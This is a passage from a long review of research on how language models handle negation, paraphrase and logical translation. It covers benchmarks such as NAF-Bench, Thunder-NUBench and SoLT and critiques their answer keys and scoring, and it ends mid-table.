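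The failures that Zhou and colleagues found are harder to excuse. "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:" is an ordinary line, and a base model that continues it with "frog" isn't helping a confused user. The large models in Vrabcová and colleagues' test, however, gave opposite answers to most pairs of ordinary sentences. Their task was easier, since they only had to say true or false and didn't need to find an alternative. Still, the contrast suggests that models repeat some answers because the questions are strange.

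Yoon and colleagues' data could help to settle the matter. People can type "not" by accident but are unlikely to do the same with "by no means", so a model that is correcting slips should repeat its answer less often after "by no means" than after "not". However, the published change rates combine all four forms of negation. In one analysis of 400 factual questions, the wording did make a difference for 150, with Gemma 3 12B changing its answer after some forms of negation and repeating it after others.

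A helpful person who suspected a slip would usually mention it, for example with "Madrid is the capital, if that's what you mean." The scoring treats that reply the same as a bare "Madrid", so for assistants such as Claude Sonnet 5, the repetition rate is an upper limit on how often the model misread the "not". A better test would give the question a purpose. If a teacher writing a quiz asks for a city that is not the capital of Spain to use as a wrong option, "Madrid" can only be a mistake.

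## "Not", "un-", synonyms and antonyms

Language models often handle "The answer is incorrect" and "The answer is not correct" differently, although the two sentences have the same truth conditions and a reader who goes by literal meaning should handle both equally well. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested both kinds of negation in yes-or-no questions. Across 29 models, average accuracy was 52.3% when the question began "Is it incorrect that…?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that…?", and 33.6% when it used "not correct" or "not valid" instead.

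### "Is it incorrect?" and "Is it not correct?"

The benchmark covers inferences with "probably", "might" and "must". In one prompt, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the question is "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The correct answer is yes, or no if "true" is changed to "false". A program generated 14,320 such prompts from 13 inference patterns, ten valid and three invalid. Hasan and colleagues turned thinking off, or set it to its lowest level, wherever a model allowed it.

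| Model | Correct with "incorrect" or "invalid" (%) | Correct with "not correct" or "not valid" (%) | "Yes" answers, prefix (%) | "Yes" answers, "not" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5 | 37.2 | 18.1 | 56.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 | 23.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6 | 13.7 | 9.9 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 58.3 |
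| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7 | 59.1 | 31.1 | 17.1 |

Guessing would score about 50%, so Sonnet's 17.5% means that it consistently understood the questions with "not" differently from the answer key. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Savir might come?" is a request for agreement, so someone who thinks he might come says "Yes", but the key requires "No". If the key were reversed for these questions, Sonnet would score 82.5% and Opus 79.2%. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the form can sound like a plea for agreement, but they count the replies as errors.

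The results for "Does it not follow that…?" support this explanation. The models averaged 29.2% on that form, against 49% to 58% on the other four negated forms in the main test. Gemma 4 31B got essentially every question right when the wording was "valid to conclude" or "invalid to conclude", but only half of those with "Does it follow" or "Does it not follow". A model would score half if it always correctly judged whether the conclusion follows but gave both questions the same answer, as most English speakers would.

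The result for "Is it not probable that…?" doesn't fit so well. This question can also invite agreement, yet accuracy on it was 56.5%, about the same as with "false" and "incorrect". Perhaps models treat "not probable" as a unit meaning "improbable", but the experiment didn't test this.

The answer key is also doubtful on some questions without "not". If Savir might be at the party, is it false that he will probably be there? The key's answer is "Yes", because "might" doesn't entail "probably". But a conclusion that doesn't follow can still be true, so the strictly literal answer is that we can't tell from the premise. A careful model that had to answer "Yes" or "No" could reasonably say "No" to both "Is it true?" and "Is it false?" This is probably part of the reason the nine best models all scored below 50% on negated questions about invalid inferences.

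Hasan and colleagues score each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose answer is no. Only nine of the 29 models exceeded 50% on this measure. Even without the negated questions, only ten did, so the doubtful items can't explain most of the failures among small models. Qwen3 0.6B, for example, answered "Yes" to almost every question.

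### Prefixes and suffixes

Tests on passages of text don't show that affixal negation is easier for models in general, despite the better scores with "incorrect". *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) uses CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain a negation, and reports accuracy separately for affixes, single words such as "not" and phrases such as "no longer".

| Model before extra training | Affixes (%) | Single words (%) | Phrases (%) |
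|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 47.0 | 46.9 | 44.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 51.3 | 57.2 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.0 | 48.9 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4 | 60.5 | 67.5 |

Only BERT did as well on affixes as on single words. These models are small, and two date from before 2020, but their results show no sign of a general advantage for "un-" and "in-". In the probability questions, the prefix probably helped because "Is it incorrect that…?" can't sound like a request for agreement.

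Tan and Blanco found that extra training on affixes helps most. They collected about 1.8 million examples from Wikipedia and trained models to predict, from one sentence, whether the next would contain a negation. Training on affixes raised RoBERTa's accuracy on CondaQA from 54.1% to 68.0%, compared with 65.2% after training on single words. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose only from 58.9% to 59.6%, which was not significant.

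Tan and Blanco suggest that models have already learned "not" well, while affixes are less familiar and more varied. The three most common single-word cues make up 65% of the single-word training data, while the three most common affixal cues make up 24% of the affixal data. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because affixes still did better when Tan and Blanco used six cues of each type equally often. For Llama 3.2 3B, though, the lead of affixes over phrases was a tenth of a point.

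Tan and Blanco's check on the effect of extra training in general also weakens the result for RoBERTa. They report that training on pairs of sentences without negation made the models worse. This was true of the other three, but RoBERTa rose to 63.9% on CondaQA. So nearly ten of the 14 points RoBERTa gained came with training that had nothing to do with negation.

### Synonyms, antonyms and the answer "False"

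Replacing a word with its antonym can have the same effect as negating it, and negating the antonym can nearly restore the original meaning. *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of such combinations. It asked models whether each of 381,300 sentences was true or false, using sentences generated from WordNet, a database of relations between words.

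One template yields "Expenditure and income are the same thing in no context", which is true because the two words are opposites. The same template yields a false sentence when filled with synonyms such as "car" and "automobile". García-Ferrero and colleagues wrote two patterns for each relation and grouped more than 20 templates into each pattern. The table gives accuracy on the negated sentences of each pattern.

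| Negated sentences about | Right answer | Flan-T5-xxl (%) | Vicuna 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | False | 98.0 and 98.5 | 84.9 and 90.1 |
| Antonyms | True | 25.6 and 21.9 | 4.6 and 12.8 |

García-Ferrero and colleagues concluded that the models tended to answer "False" whenever a sentence contained a negation. This made them right about negated synonyms and wrong about negated antonyms, whatever they knew about the words. The errors probably don't reflect a failure to understand antonyms, because the same models were usually right about antonyms in sentences without negation, where Flan-T5 scored 96.4% and 82.1%. Flan-T5 also scored only 6.2% on negated sentences that paired unrelated things, such as "Bills are never part of human bodies", where the answer is usually "True".

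The sentences are also odd. Two native speakers checked a sample and agreed with about 90% of the labels, but one thought a person might say only 20% of the sentences, and the other thought 46%.

Later work suggests that prompts can change this tendency. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana tested prompts that warn the model about negation or give it a persona. These raised accuracy by up to 25.14% on the negated sentences with unrelated words, but by no more than 3.17% overall. The two maxima may come from different models, but if they come from the same one, the prompts mostly made it more likely to answer "True", which led to more errors on other sentences.

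*As Easy as Rocket Science* (Owers, Simpson and Lewis, 2026) uses a cleaner test, without "True" and "False" in the answers. It has 256 short literal sentences with synonyms and antonyms. For example, the model reads "This is boring" and chooses between "It's fun" and "It's not fun". The Llama 3 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini were mostly right when they saw both options, with similar accuracy whether or not the correct option contained "not". All of these models date from 2024, so the failure on antonyms that García-Ferrero and colleagues recorded in 2023 had largely disappeared within about a year, at least in this easier format. Truong and colleagues' finding that most models were near chance at telling synonyms from antonyms also dates from 2023.

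"Boring" and "fun" are contraries, like "cold" and "hot", so "boring" entails "not fun", but "not fun" doesn't entail "boring". The set tests only the valid direction, so it can't show whether a model treats "not fun" as if it meant "boring".

### Similes that negate

Owers and colleagues built the literal sentences as a control for a harder test. "This is as fun as stubbing your toe" contains no negative word, but it means this is not fun at all. "This is as fun as a bowl of nachos" has the same form and means the opposite. The model has to use background knowledge about stubbed toes and nachos to infer which sentence is negative.

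The researchers labelled 9,110 sentences from Fig-QA, an existing set of figurative sentences. These included 1,649 similes that negate the adjective and 1,653 that strengthen it. On a smaller test set, people chose the right paraphrase for 93.4% of the negating similes and 94.0% of the strengthening ones. When models chose between two paraphrases, they did well on the strengthening similes, but all except Llama 3.1 405B did significantly worse on the negating ones. On the smaller set, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o did not differ significantly from people overall.

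The pattern reversed when the researchers appended "In other words," and each paraphrase in turn to the simile, and compared the probabilities that the model gave the paraphrases. Overall accuracy fell to between 70% and 74%, and the Llama models did better on negating similes than on strengthening ones. Owers and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain many ironic similes. Another explanation is the way they compared the paraphrases. They averaged the probability over the words of each paraphrase, and "It's not fun at all" ends in a stock phrase whose last word is easy to predict. That would favour the negative paraphrase after any simile, raising scores on negating similes and lowering them on strengthening ones. Cho's comparison of probabilities with direct questions about "good" and "excellent" had a similar problem with sentences that contain "not".

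These errors are mostly about implied meaning, because the simile literally only compares two amounts of fun. The same models usually inferred "not fun" from "boring", so their lower scores on negating similes show a weakness in recognising irony more than in handling "not".

### "He should not rob the store"

Errors in handling "not" matter more when a model gives advice. Elkins and Chun (2026) put 14 moral dilemmas to 16 models in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford an operation that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store where he has just finished a job. The model is given either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store" and must agree or disagree. Disagreeing with the second statement counts as endorsing the robbery.

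By this measure, four small open models with one to four billion parameters endorsed the action 24% of the time when the proposal contained "should" and 77% of the time when it contained "should not". They endorsed it 100% of the time with a longer wording, "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", although Elkins and Chun caution that this wording changes more than the "not".

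The models agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" about 23% of the time, so they disagreed with roughly three in four proposals under either wording. The 77% comes from counting disagreement with "should not" as endorsement, which makes it look as if the models took a prohibition for a permission. Elkins and Chun call the similar responses to both wordings negation-blindness, but a habit of answering "disagree" would have the same effect.

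Two of Elkins and Chun's own cases are evidence against the view that models ignore "not". In the robbery dilemma, the small open models agreed with "should" 52% of the time and never with "should not", whereas a model that ignored the "not" would have agreed equally often with both. In another dilemma, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The open models always agreed that he should fire and always disagreed that he should not. These answers are consistent, though Elkins and Chun cite them as a case of the models ignoring the "not".

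"Disagree" is also ambiguous here, because the prompt didn't say what the model was agreeing or disagreeing with. A model that answers "disagree" to "He should not rob the store" may be objecting to the robbery. Two people coded 198 of the replies, including the explanations that models wrote after choosing. Of the 102 replies that the automatic measure counted as endorsements, 39 did not endorse the action, and 25 of those opposed it when read as a whole. After correcting for how the sample was drawn, the coders found that support for the action fell slightly, from 34% of replies with "should" to 26% with "should not".

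The ambiguity doesn't explain everything. On the robbery, the American commercial models went from 40% endorsement with "should" to 98% with "should not". Part of this swing is probably real, because the coders agreed with the automatic measure much better for these models than for the small open ones (a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.74 against 0.25). The models also had to choose before they wrote any explanation. On an index of how much a model's endorsements vary with the wording, Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without it.

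### Which option negates the whole sentence?

In all of these tests, a model can fail because of the question's wording or the answer labels. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) therefore tests the logic more directly, by giving the model a sentence and asking it to pick the negation from four options. The benchmark, published in the Findings of EACL 2026, has 1,261 test items, mostly built on long factual sentences.

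A short example from their guidelines is "He submitted the report and attended the meeting." Let P stand for "he submitted the report" and Q for "he attended the meeting". The sentence is P ∧ Q, and its negation is ¬(P ∧ Q), which is equivalent to ¬P ∨ ¬Q. The four options could then be:

- **Standard negation:** "He did not submit the report or did not attend the meeting" (¬P ∨ ¬Q).
- **Local negation:** "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting" (P ∧ ¬Q).
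- **Contradiction:** "He kept the report to himself and attended the meeting" (¬P ∧ Q).
- **Paraphrase:** "He handed in the report and was present at the meeting" (P ∧ Q).

| What happened | Original | Standard negation | Local negation | Contradiction | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report and meeting | True | False | False | False | True |
| Report only | False | True | True | False | False |
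| Meeting only | False | True | False | True | False |
| Neither | False | True | False | False | False |

Only the standard negation has the opposite truth value to the original in every row. The local negation and the contradiction can't be true when the original is, but all three are false if he did neither thing. So and colleagues accept "dead" as a negation of "alive" but count "unhappy" as only a contradiction of "happy", because someone can be neither happy nor unhappy.

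Random guessing would score 25%. Accuracy rose with model size in the Qwen3 family. Llama 3.1 8B, whose errors So and colleagues analyse in detail, scored 46% to 54% without examples, depending on the prompt, and 63% to 67% with five examples. After training on 3,772 sentences paired with their negations, it scored 64% to 79%.

Choosing the local negation accounted for 66% to 88% of this model's errors. The model rarely picked the paraphrase, so it nearly always detected that something had to be negated. A model that only looked for a "not" would choose between the standard and local negations at random and score about 50%, close to Llama's score without examples. Compound sentences like the one about the report were the hardest, and without examples the model picked the local negation in 48% to 59% of them.

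The test is not easy for people either. So and colleagues report that people did well on average but unevenly. The test also includes about 200 conditionals, where the answer key is debatable. In the key, the negation of "If I study hard, I will pass the bar exam" is "I study hard and I won't pass", which follows from the truth table. Many people prefer "If I study hard, I won't pass". On Stalnaker's account of "if", they are right. Both conditionals are about the situation where I study hard that is most like the actual one. I either pass or don't in that situation, so exactly one of the conditionals is true.

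### Logic or words?

Small models fail at both the logic of negation and the words that express it. The evidence suggests that the strongest models in these tests have trouble mainly with the words.

The clearest evidence about how models handle negation words comes from a training experiment. García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Vicuna 13B on sentences without negation and sentences where the negation applies to the whole clause, as in "Kissing is not commonly done by engineers". The model was about 96% accurate on new sentences of the same types. When the negation sat inside a phrase, as in "Bricks are made of clay in no context", accuracy dropped to 34.6%, well below chance. A model that had learned to reverse a truth value should have done so for "in no context" too. Vicuna had instead learned that particular words in particular places reverse the answer. However, a wrong answer doesn't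 prove that a model lacks the operation, since Zhou and colleagues found that some components of open models process "not" correctly before later layers spoil the result.

Llama 3.1 8B makes a different kind of error on compound sentences. It responds to the explicit "not" but doesn't work out which part of the sentence the negation has to cover. That is a failure of logic, though in a small model from 2024 that answered without reasoning first. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model, judged "valid" and "invalid" conclusions almost perfectly under similar conditions, but still failed most of the questions that begin "Does it not follow".

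## Constructed sentences, free paraphrases and translation into logic

Many of the sentences in the negation tests came from templates, and models still got many of them wrong, so a regular form doesn't by itself make a sentence easy. To find out whether free wording is harder, researchers have to test the same models on template sentences and on free paraphrases with the same meaning. If the meaning differs, a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

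### One formula for several sentences

These three sentences have the same truth conditions:

- Tom likes every cat that is red.
- If a cat is red, Tom likes it.
- There is no red cat that Tom doesn't like.

One formula of first-order logic, the notation with ∀ and ∃, covers all of them:

∀x((cat(x) ∧ red(x)) → like(Tom, x)).

The last sentence translates more directly as ¬∃x(cat(x) ∧ red(x) ∧ ¬like(Tom, x)). A solver, a program that works out what follows from formulas, can prove that the two formulas are equivalent. A tester can therefore accept any correct formula, however the model wrote it.

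Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, split translation into choosing the symbols, such as cat(x), and writing the formula with them. Earlier tests scored both at once and gave conflicting results for GPT-4. In the test for FOLIO, a set of short logic problems written by experts, a solver drew a conclusion from the model's formulas. GPT-4 got about 52% of these conclusions right without being shown examples, but one mistranslated sentence could lower the score as much as a whole mistranslated story. On another set, MALLS, GPT-4 scored around 80% on a measure based on truth tables. That measure ignores the difference between ∀ and ∃, so a model that wrote "some" for "every" could get full marks.

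Brunello and colleagues instead gave each model the symbols and their meanings, then used a solver to check whether the model's formula was equivalent to a reference formula.

| Model | Logic course exercises (%) | FOLIO sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94 | 80 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85 | 74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 | 73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 | 72 |

They conclude that such models have "a genuine grasp of sentence-level logic". The FOLIO scores are probably too low, because some reference formulas are wrong. For "Some musicians love music", the reference is ∃x(Musician(x) → Love(x, music)), which is true if anything is not a musician. o3-mini correctly used ∧ instead of → and was marked wrong. Brunello and colleagues examined 302 sentences that both OpenAI models had failed on every attempt, and found the reference wrong in 93. If o3-mini was right on all 93, its score would rise from 80% to about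 86%. More reference errors could explain the remaining gap between FOLIO and the exercises, but so could FOLIO's more natural English.

The new test is also easier in one respect, because a model given the symbols never has to decide whether two different words stand for the same thing.

Because the models might have memorised the data, the researchers added tasks with freshly generated formulas. o3-mini picked the right formula from a set with up to eight near misses for 100% of the exercises and 95% of the FOLIO sentences. Ranking formulas by closeness to the sentence was harder, especially placing the sentence's two negations last, which Qwen3-30B did for only 62% of the exercises and 72% of the FOLIO sentences.

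That last criterion is debatable. The negation of the sentence about Tom means that there is some red cat he doesn't like. A near miss with one added "not" means that he likes no red cat, which most people would consider further from the original. A model that ranks the near miss last fails the criterion, even though its answer is sensible.

### Mathematical statements in other words

*Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (Moore and Shah, 2025) examines how rewording affects the translation of mathematics into Isabelle and Lean 4, languages for writing proofs that a computer can check. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote paraphrases, and each then translated both sets. Moore and Shah scored meaning with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, and syntax by whether the translation compiled, meaning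 that the proof language accepted it. The table gives the share of translations that compiled at the first attempt.

| Translator and target | Original wording (%) | GPT-4o-mini's paraphrase (%) | Claude's paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Isabelle | 12.3 | 20.9 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Lean 4 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Isabelle | 10.7 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Lean 4 | 37.5 | 45.3 | 47.2 |

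The share rose in five of the eight comparisons and BLEU rose in seven, so there is little evidence here that paraphrase hurts. Both likely rose because the models wrote the paraphrases from the formal statement, not from the original English sentence. Their English therefore probably followed the formula's structure, which made it easier to translate back.

The methods for scoring meaning are weak too. On Brunello and colleagues' own data, the correlation between BLEU and the solver's verdicts ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. A statement that compiles can still state the wrong theorem. The only check on the paraphrases was a similarity score from an embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers. The scores were 64% to 72% for one benchmark and 62% to 78% for the other. In Brunello and colleagues' tests, newer embedding models picked the right English sentence from a set of near misses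 only 58% to 82% of the time. The near misses differed in details such as a "not", or "some" instead of "every", which are the changes such a check most needs to catch.

Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, controlled meaning more tightly. They wrote 60 fixed rewording rules, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever", and cited a textbook for each to show that it preserves meaning. Rewording barely changed the overall success rate. On university-level theorems, 11.7% of GPT-5.4's translations compiled with the original wording and 11.4% with the reworded version.

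Feng and colleagues emphasise instead that the two translations of a pair were equivalent in only 19% to 56% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, because they count a pair as inconsistent if either translation fails to compile, and for these four models both compiled in only 7% to 21% of pairs.

When both compiled, they nearly always meant the same thing. Many failures were coding errors, such as writing "SimpleGroup" where Lean's library has "IsSimpleGroup". But the pairs that compiled are presumably the easier ones, so we can't judge from them how well the models understood the rest. Outside mathematics, *NL2LOGIC* (2026) also suggests that writing the formula is part of the difficulty. Its method has a model build each formula piece by piece from the top down. This gave almost perfect syntax and improved semantic accuracy by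 30% on three sets of problems, including FOLIO.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, had seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, translate whole proofs into Lean 4. The correctness of the translations varied when another model had rewritten the proof in a different style. The researchers also altered single steps. For example, 2x + 3 = 17 gives 2x = 14, but an altered proof might have 2x = 16. A faithful translation keeps the 16, but the models often restored the original content. Translating a proof can't reveal its errors if the model silently corrects them. The models may have treated the alteration as a slip, as they may also do with the "not" when they answer "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

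### More than 50,000 reworded questions

The largest test of rewording used ordinary benchmark questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) took 52,966 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of nearly every one, and tested 34 models on them.

The paper reports a significant drop in accuracy but gives no single figure for it. Average accuracy was 54% on both the first and last paraphrases. The scores it lists for the original wording average about 59%, so the drop is roughly five points, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same questions. On MMLU, a benchmark of school and university subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse on reworded questions. Models changed their answer at least once across the six wordings on between 15% and 30% of questions. The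 ranking of the models hardly changed.

Nobody checked by hand whether the paraphrases kept the meaning of the questions. Lunardi and colleagues argue that the paraphrases did, because the number of different answers grew steadily as they added paraphrases. But that number would also have grown if some paraphrases had changed the question.

The instructions to GPT-4o mini make this a real possibility. The model had to avoid negations, but "Which of these is not a mammal?" is hard to reword faithfully without one. It also had to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". In HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, the task is to choose which of four endings best continues a text, so the question no longer makes sense if the paraphrase already supplies an ending.

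Even when a paraphrase keeps the meaning, a drop in score may not show a failure to understand. A model that saw the original question during training can benefit less from memory when the words change. In that case, the score on the original wording was too high.

Two studies from October 2026 found smaller losses. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides and found no detectable change in accuracy under paraphrase. But 8% to 23% of the answers changed, so the changes that hurt accuracy must have roughly balanced those that helped. A doctor who asks about the same slide twice in different words may therefore get different answers. *SecJev* (2026), on small models for security decisions, reports losses of 0.07 to 0.93 percentage points, with 95% to 98% of answers unchanged. A few paraphrases that altered the meaning could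 account for some of the changed answers, but neither study found a large average loss.

### The same logic problems in uniform and varied wording

None of these tests compares template wording with freer wording of the same problems. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It reworded five sets of logic problems, most of them built from templates or written in very uniform language, to make a version called SoLT.

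*QMFOL* (2026) explains that templates preserve the logic but limit variety, while free wording by people or models can damage the logic. Li, Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid this damage by changing only expressions that occur more than once in a problem. They substituted synonyms, paraphrased short phrases or restructured sentences, then discarded candidates that an embedding model scored as too different from the original.

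Unlike Lunardi and colleagues, they also had people check the rewording. Three specialists gave the reworded problems average scores between 4.3 and 4.9 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning and logic. In a separate test, people solved 196 of 200 original problems and 188 of 200 reworded ones.

Each model translated the problems into formulas, and a solver worked out the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. ProofWriter appears twice because the researchers ran it with two solvers.

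| Problem set | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, reworded | DeepSeek-V3, original | DeepSeek-V3, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 90.5 | 46.4 | 87.8 | 57.2 |
| LogicDeduction | 96.0 | 72.0 | 89.6 | 59.1 |
| ProofWriter, Prover9 | 95.5 | 65.4 | 99.2 | 53.0 |
| ProofWriter, PyKE | 83.4 | 58.8 | 82.8 | 50.7 |
| ProverQA | 86.8 | 58.2 | 85.8 | 50.9 |
| FOLIO | 73.8 | 44.2 | 72.5 | 22.1 |

GPT-4 lost 30 points on average and DeepSeek-V3 lost 37, while people lost four. (The article's text gives an overall fall from 0.51 to 0.24, which doesn't match these results.)

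Most of the loss comes from the choice of symbols. If a problem says that every student is tired and that Anna is a pupil, a model may write ∀x(Student(x) → Tired(x)) and Pupil(Anna). Each formula is a fair translation of its sentence, but the solver can't conclude that Anna is tired because nothing connects Pupil to Student. GPT-4 used almost exactly one symbol per concept on the original problems, but 0.30 to 0.59 extra symbols per concept on the reworded ones.

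In a smaller trial, the researchers made at most two changes to each problem by hand. GPT-4's score fell by about 27 points with pronouns and indirect descriptions, 22 with synonyms, 13 with changes in part of speech, and 11 with changes in sentence structure, such as from active to passive. So the model had more trouble recognising that two expressions refer to the same thing than following a rearranged sentence.

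Telling the models, with examples, to use one symbol per concept made no significant difference. Having them keep a running table of expressions and symbols raised GPT-4's average on the reworded problems from 57% to 81%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 49% to 80%. The models could therefore often match expressions for the same concept when the procedure required it.

Part of the loss may come from the models being too literal. "Pupil" and "student" aren't perfect synonyms, so to treat them as one concept, a reader has to assume that the writer is still talking about the same people. Human readers do this without noticing, but it goes slightly beyond the literal meaning of the words.

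SoLT gives limited support to the claim that constructed wording is easier. The models it tested are old, so it doesn't show how current models would do, and its reworded problems are still altered templates rather than sentences that people wrote freely. The solver also magnifies small errors, because one stray symbol can break a whole chain of reasoning. A model that answered directly might easily recognize that "pupil" and "student" mean the same thing.

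### Rules that give "not" a special meaning

Even when the wording is perfectly regular, a model must work out what "not" means. In what computer scientists call negation as failure, "not q" counts as true when nothing in the rules establishes q. Travellers reason this way when they conclude that no train runs at 3 a.m. because the timetable lists none. The testers behind the 40 comprehension questions relied on a similar assumption when they counted "no" as the correct answer to whether Molly was kissed.

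Negation as failure itself comes in several versions. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, built NAF-Bench to test whether models can follow the version that the prompt names. The differences show up when rules form a loop:

- p if not q.
- q if not p.

In classical logic, each rule is equivalent to p ∨ q, so it follows only that at least one of p and q is true. The stable-model semantics instead starts with a set of statements, treats everything outside it as false, and applies the rules. It accepts the set only if the rules produce exactly that set.

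| Set tried | What the rules produce | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| p only | p | Yes |
| q only | q | Yes |
| Neither | p and q | No |
| Both | Nothing | No |

This leaves two stable models, and p is true in only one of them. So p counts as true on the credulous reading, which requires it to be true in at least one model, but not on the sceptical reading, which requires all of them.

The well-founded semantics builds up from what is already settled instead of choosing between the sets. It can establish p only if q is false, and q only if p is false, so it never settles either. Both are undefined, and the right answer is "cannot be determined". NAF-Bench also includes the procedure that the programming language Prolog uses, which would loop forever here.

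The main test has 120 similarly sized sets of rules, written in uniform sentences such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true". Solvers computed the correct answer under each reading. The table shows how often models gave the correct answer for that reading when the prompt named it.

| Model | Credulous (%) | Sceptical (%) | Well-founded (%) | Prolog (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
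| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 |

The two strongest models solve the task at this size. The open models' scores may be too high or too low as measures of their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's 31% is too low, because on the undefined items it concluded "undefined" in 80% of its reasoning traces but chose the matching option in only 26%.

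Other scores overstate the models' ability. A loop of three such rules has no stable model, so on the sceptical reading the answer is yes by default, just as "all students passed" is true when there are no students. Qwen2.5-Coder got 23 of these 30 items right, but mentioned that there was no stable model in only one of those 23 answers. On the credulous reading of the same 30 rule sets, where the answer is no, it got three right. It had apparently ignored the loop and followed the rules to a "yes".

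The open models were also unstable when the wording was uniform. When Bao and colleagues put the same rules in four different orders, these models changed their answers in 54% to 67% of cases, compared with at most 1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Retelling the rules with a different story, such as a sensor alarm or an audit, changed the open models' answers in 23% to 41% of cases.

When the prompt named no reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on all 120 items. They gave a definite answer only if every consistent way of resolving the loop led to it. Bao and colleagues point out that this approach matches none of their four readings. But on the rule sets with loops, it gives the same answers as classical logic, where "p if not q" means p ∨ q. So by default the two models answered as a literal reader would.

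### What translating first repairs

Bao and colleagues also had the open models translate the rules into a small program and left the reasoning to a solver that applied the well-founded semantics. On 44 new rule sets, Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy rose from 59% to 95%, DeepSeek-R1's from 62% to 89% and Llama 3's from 49% to 74%. These figures exclude replies without a usable answer. If those replies are counted as wrong, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 45% to 77%.

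The models could thus mostly read the rules but couldn't reliably apply the named meaning of "not", which the solver applied for them. Asking the models to work out the value of every statement before answering raised accuracy by 7 to 23 points, a smaller gain than with the solver.

Translation worked on NAF-Bench because each statement keeps one name throughout, so the model never had to recognise one concept under two descriptions, as it did on SoLT, where translation broke down. The NAF-Bench prompt also explained how to write phrases such as "if and only if … does not" as rules. A solver can correct errors of reasoning, but not a translation that treats one concept as two.

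In a small training experiment in the same study, Gemma 3 4B did better on bare logical wording than on stories, but this advantage disappeared after it was trained on stories. The test used 44 rule sets, each with an abstract version and a story version generated from templates. Before training, the model solved 30 of the abstract versions and 18 of the story versions. After Bao and colleagues trained it on worked solutions in the story wording, it solved 28 of the abstract versions and 40 of the story versions.

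## Rule-based and prompted judges on controlled sentence pairs

In several tests of rewording, a program decided whether two texts meant the same thing. Brunello and colleagues used a logic solver, Moore and Shah used BLEU, and others used embedding models. These semantic judges make mistakes. Researchers measure them by building pairs of texts whose relation they already know, for example by adding "not" to a sentence, and checking which pairs a judge accepts as equivalent.

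### How each judge reaches a verdict

The simplest rule is exact match, which accepts two texts only if they are identical, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. It never accepts a text with the opposite meaning, but it also rejects every paraphrase. Such rules work when only a few answers are possible. Bao and colleagues scored replies about rules with "not" by using a pattern-matching program to extract the truth values each reply gave for two of the statements, then comparing them with the solver's.

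Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. If one text has m words, the other has n, and they share c, then precision is c/n, recall is c/m, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2c / (m + n).

If the reference is "The drug is safe", then "The drug is not safe" shares four of its five words with the reference and has a word-overlap F1 of 8/9, or 0.89. "The medicine is harmless" shares only "the" and "is", so its F1 is 4/8, or 0.50. Any cut-off low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the negation.

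A logic solver has the reverse problem. It can prove that Safe(drug) and ¬Safe(drug) contradict each other, but it finds no relation between Safe(drug) and Harmless(medicine) unless someone adds rules that connect the symbols. It also needs the sentences to be translated correctly into formulas, which even o3-mini didn't always do.

| Compared with "The drug is safe" | Same meaning? | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 | Solver without a dictionary |
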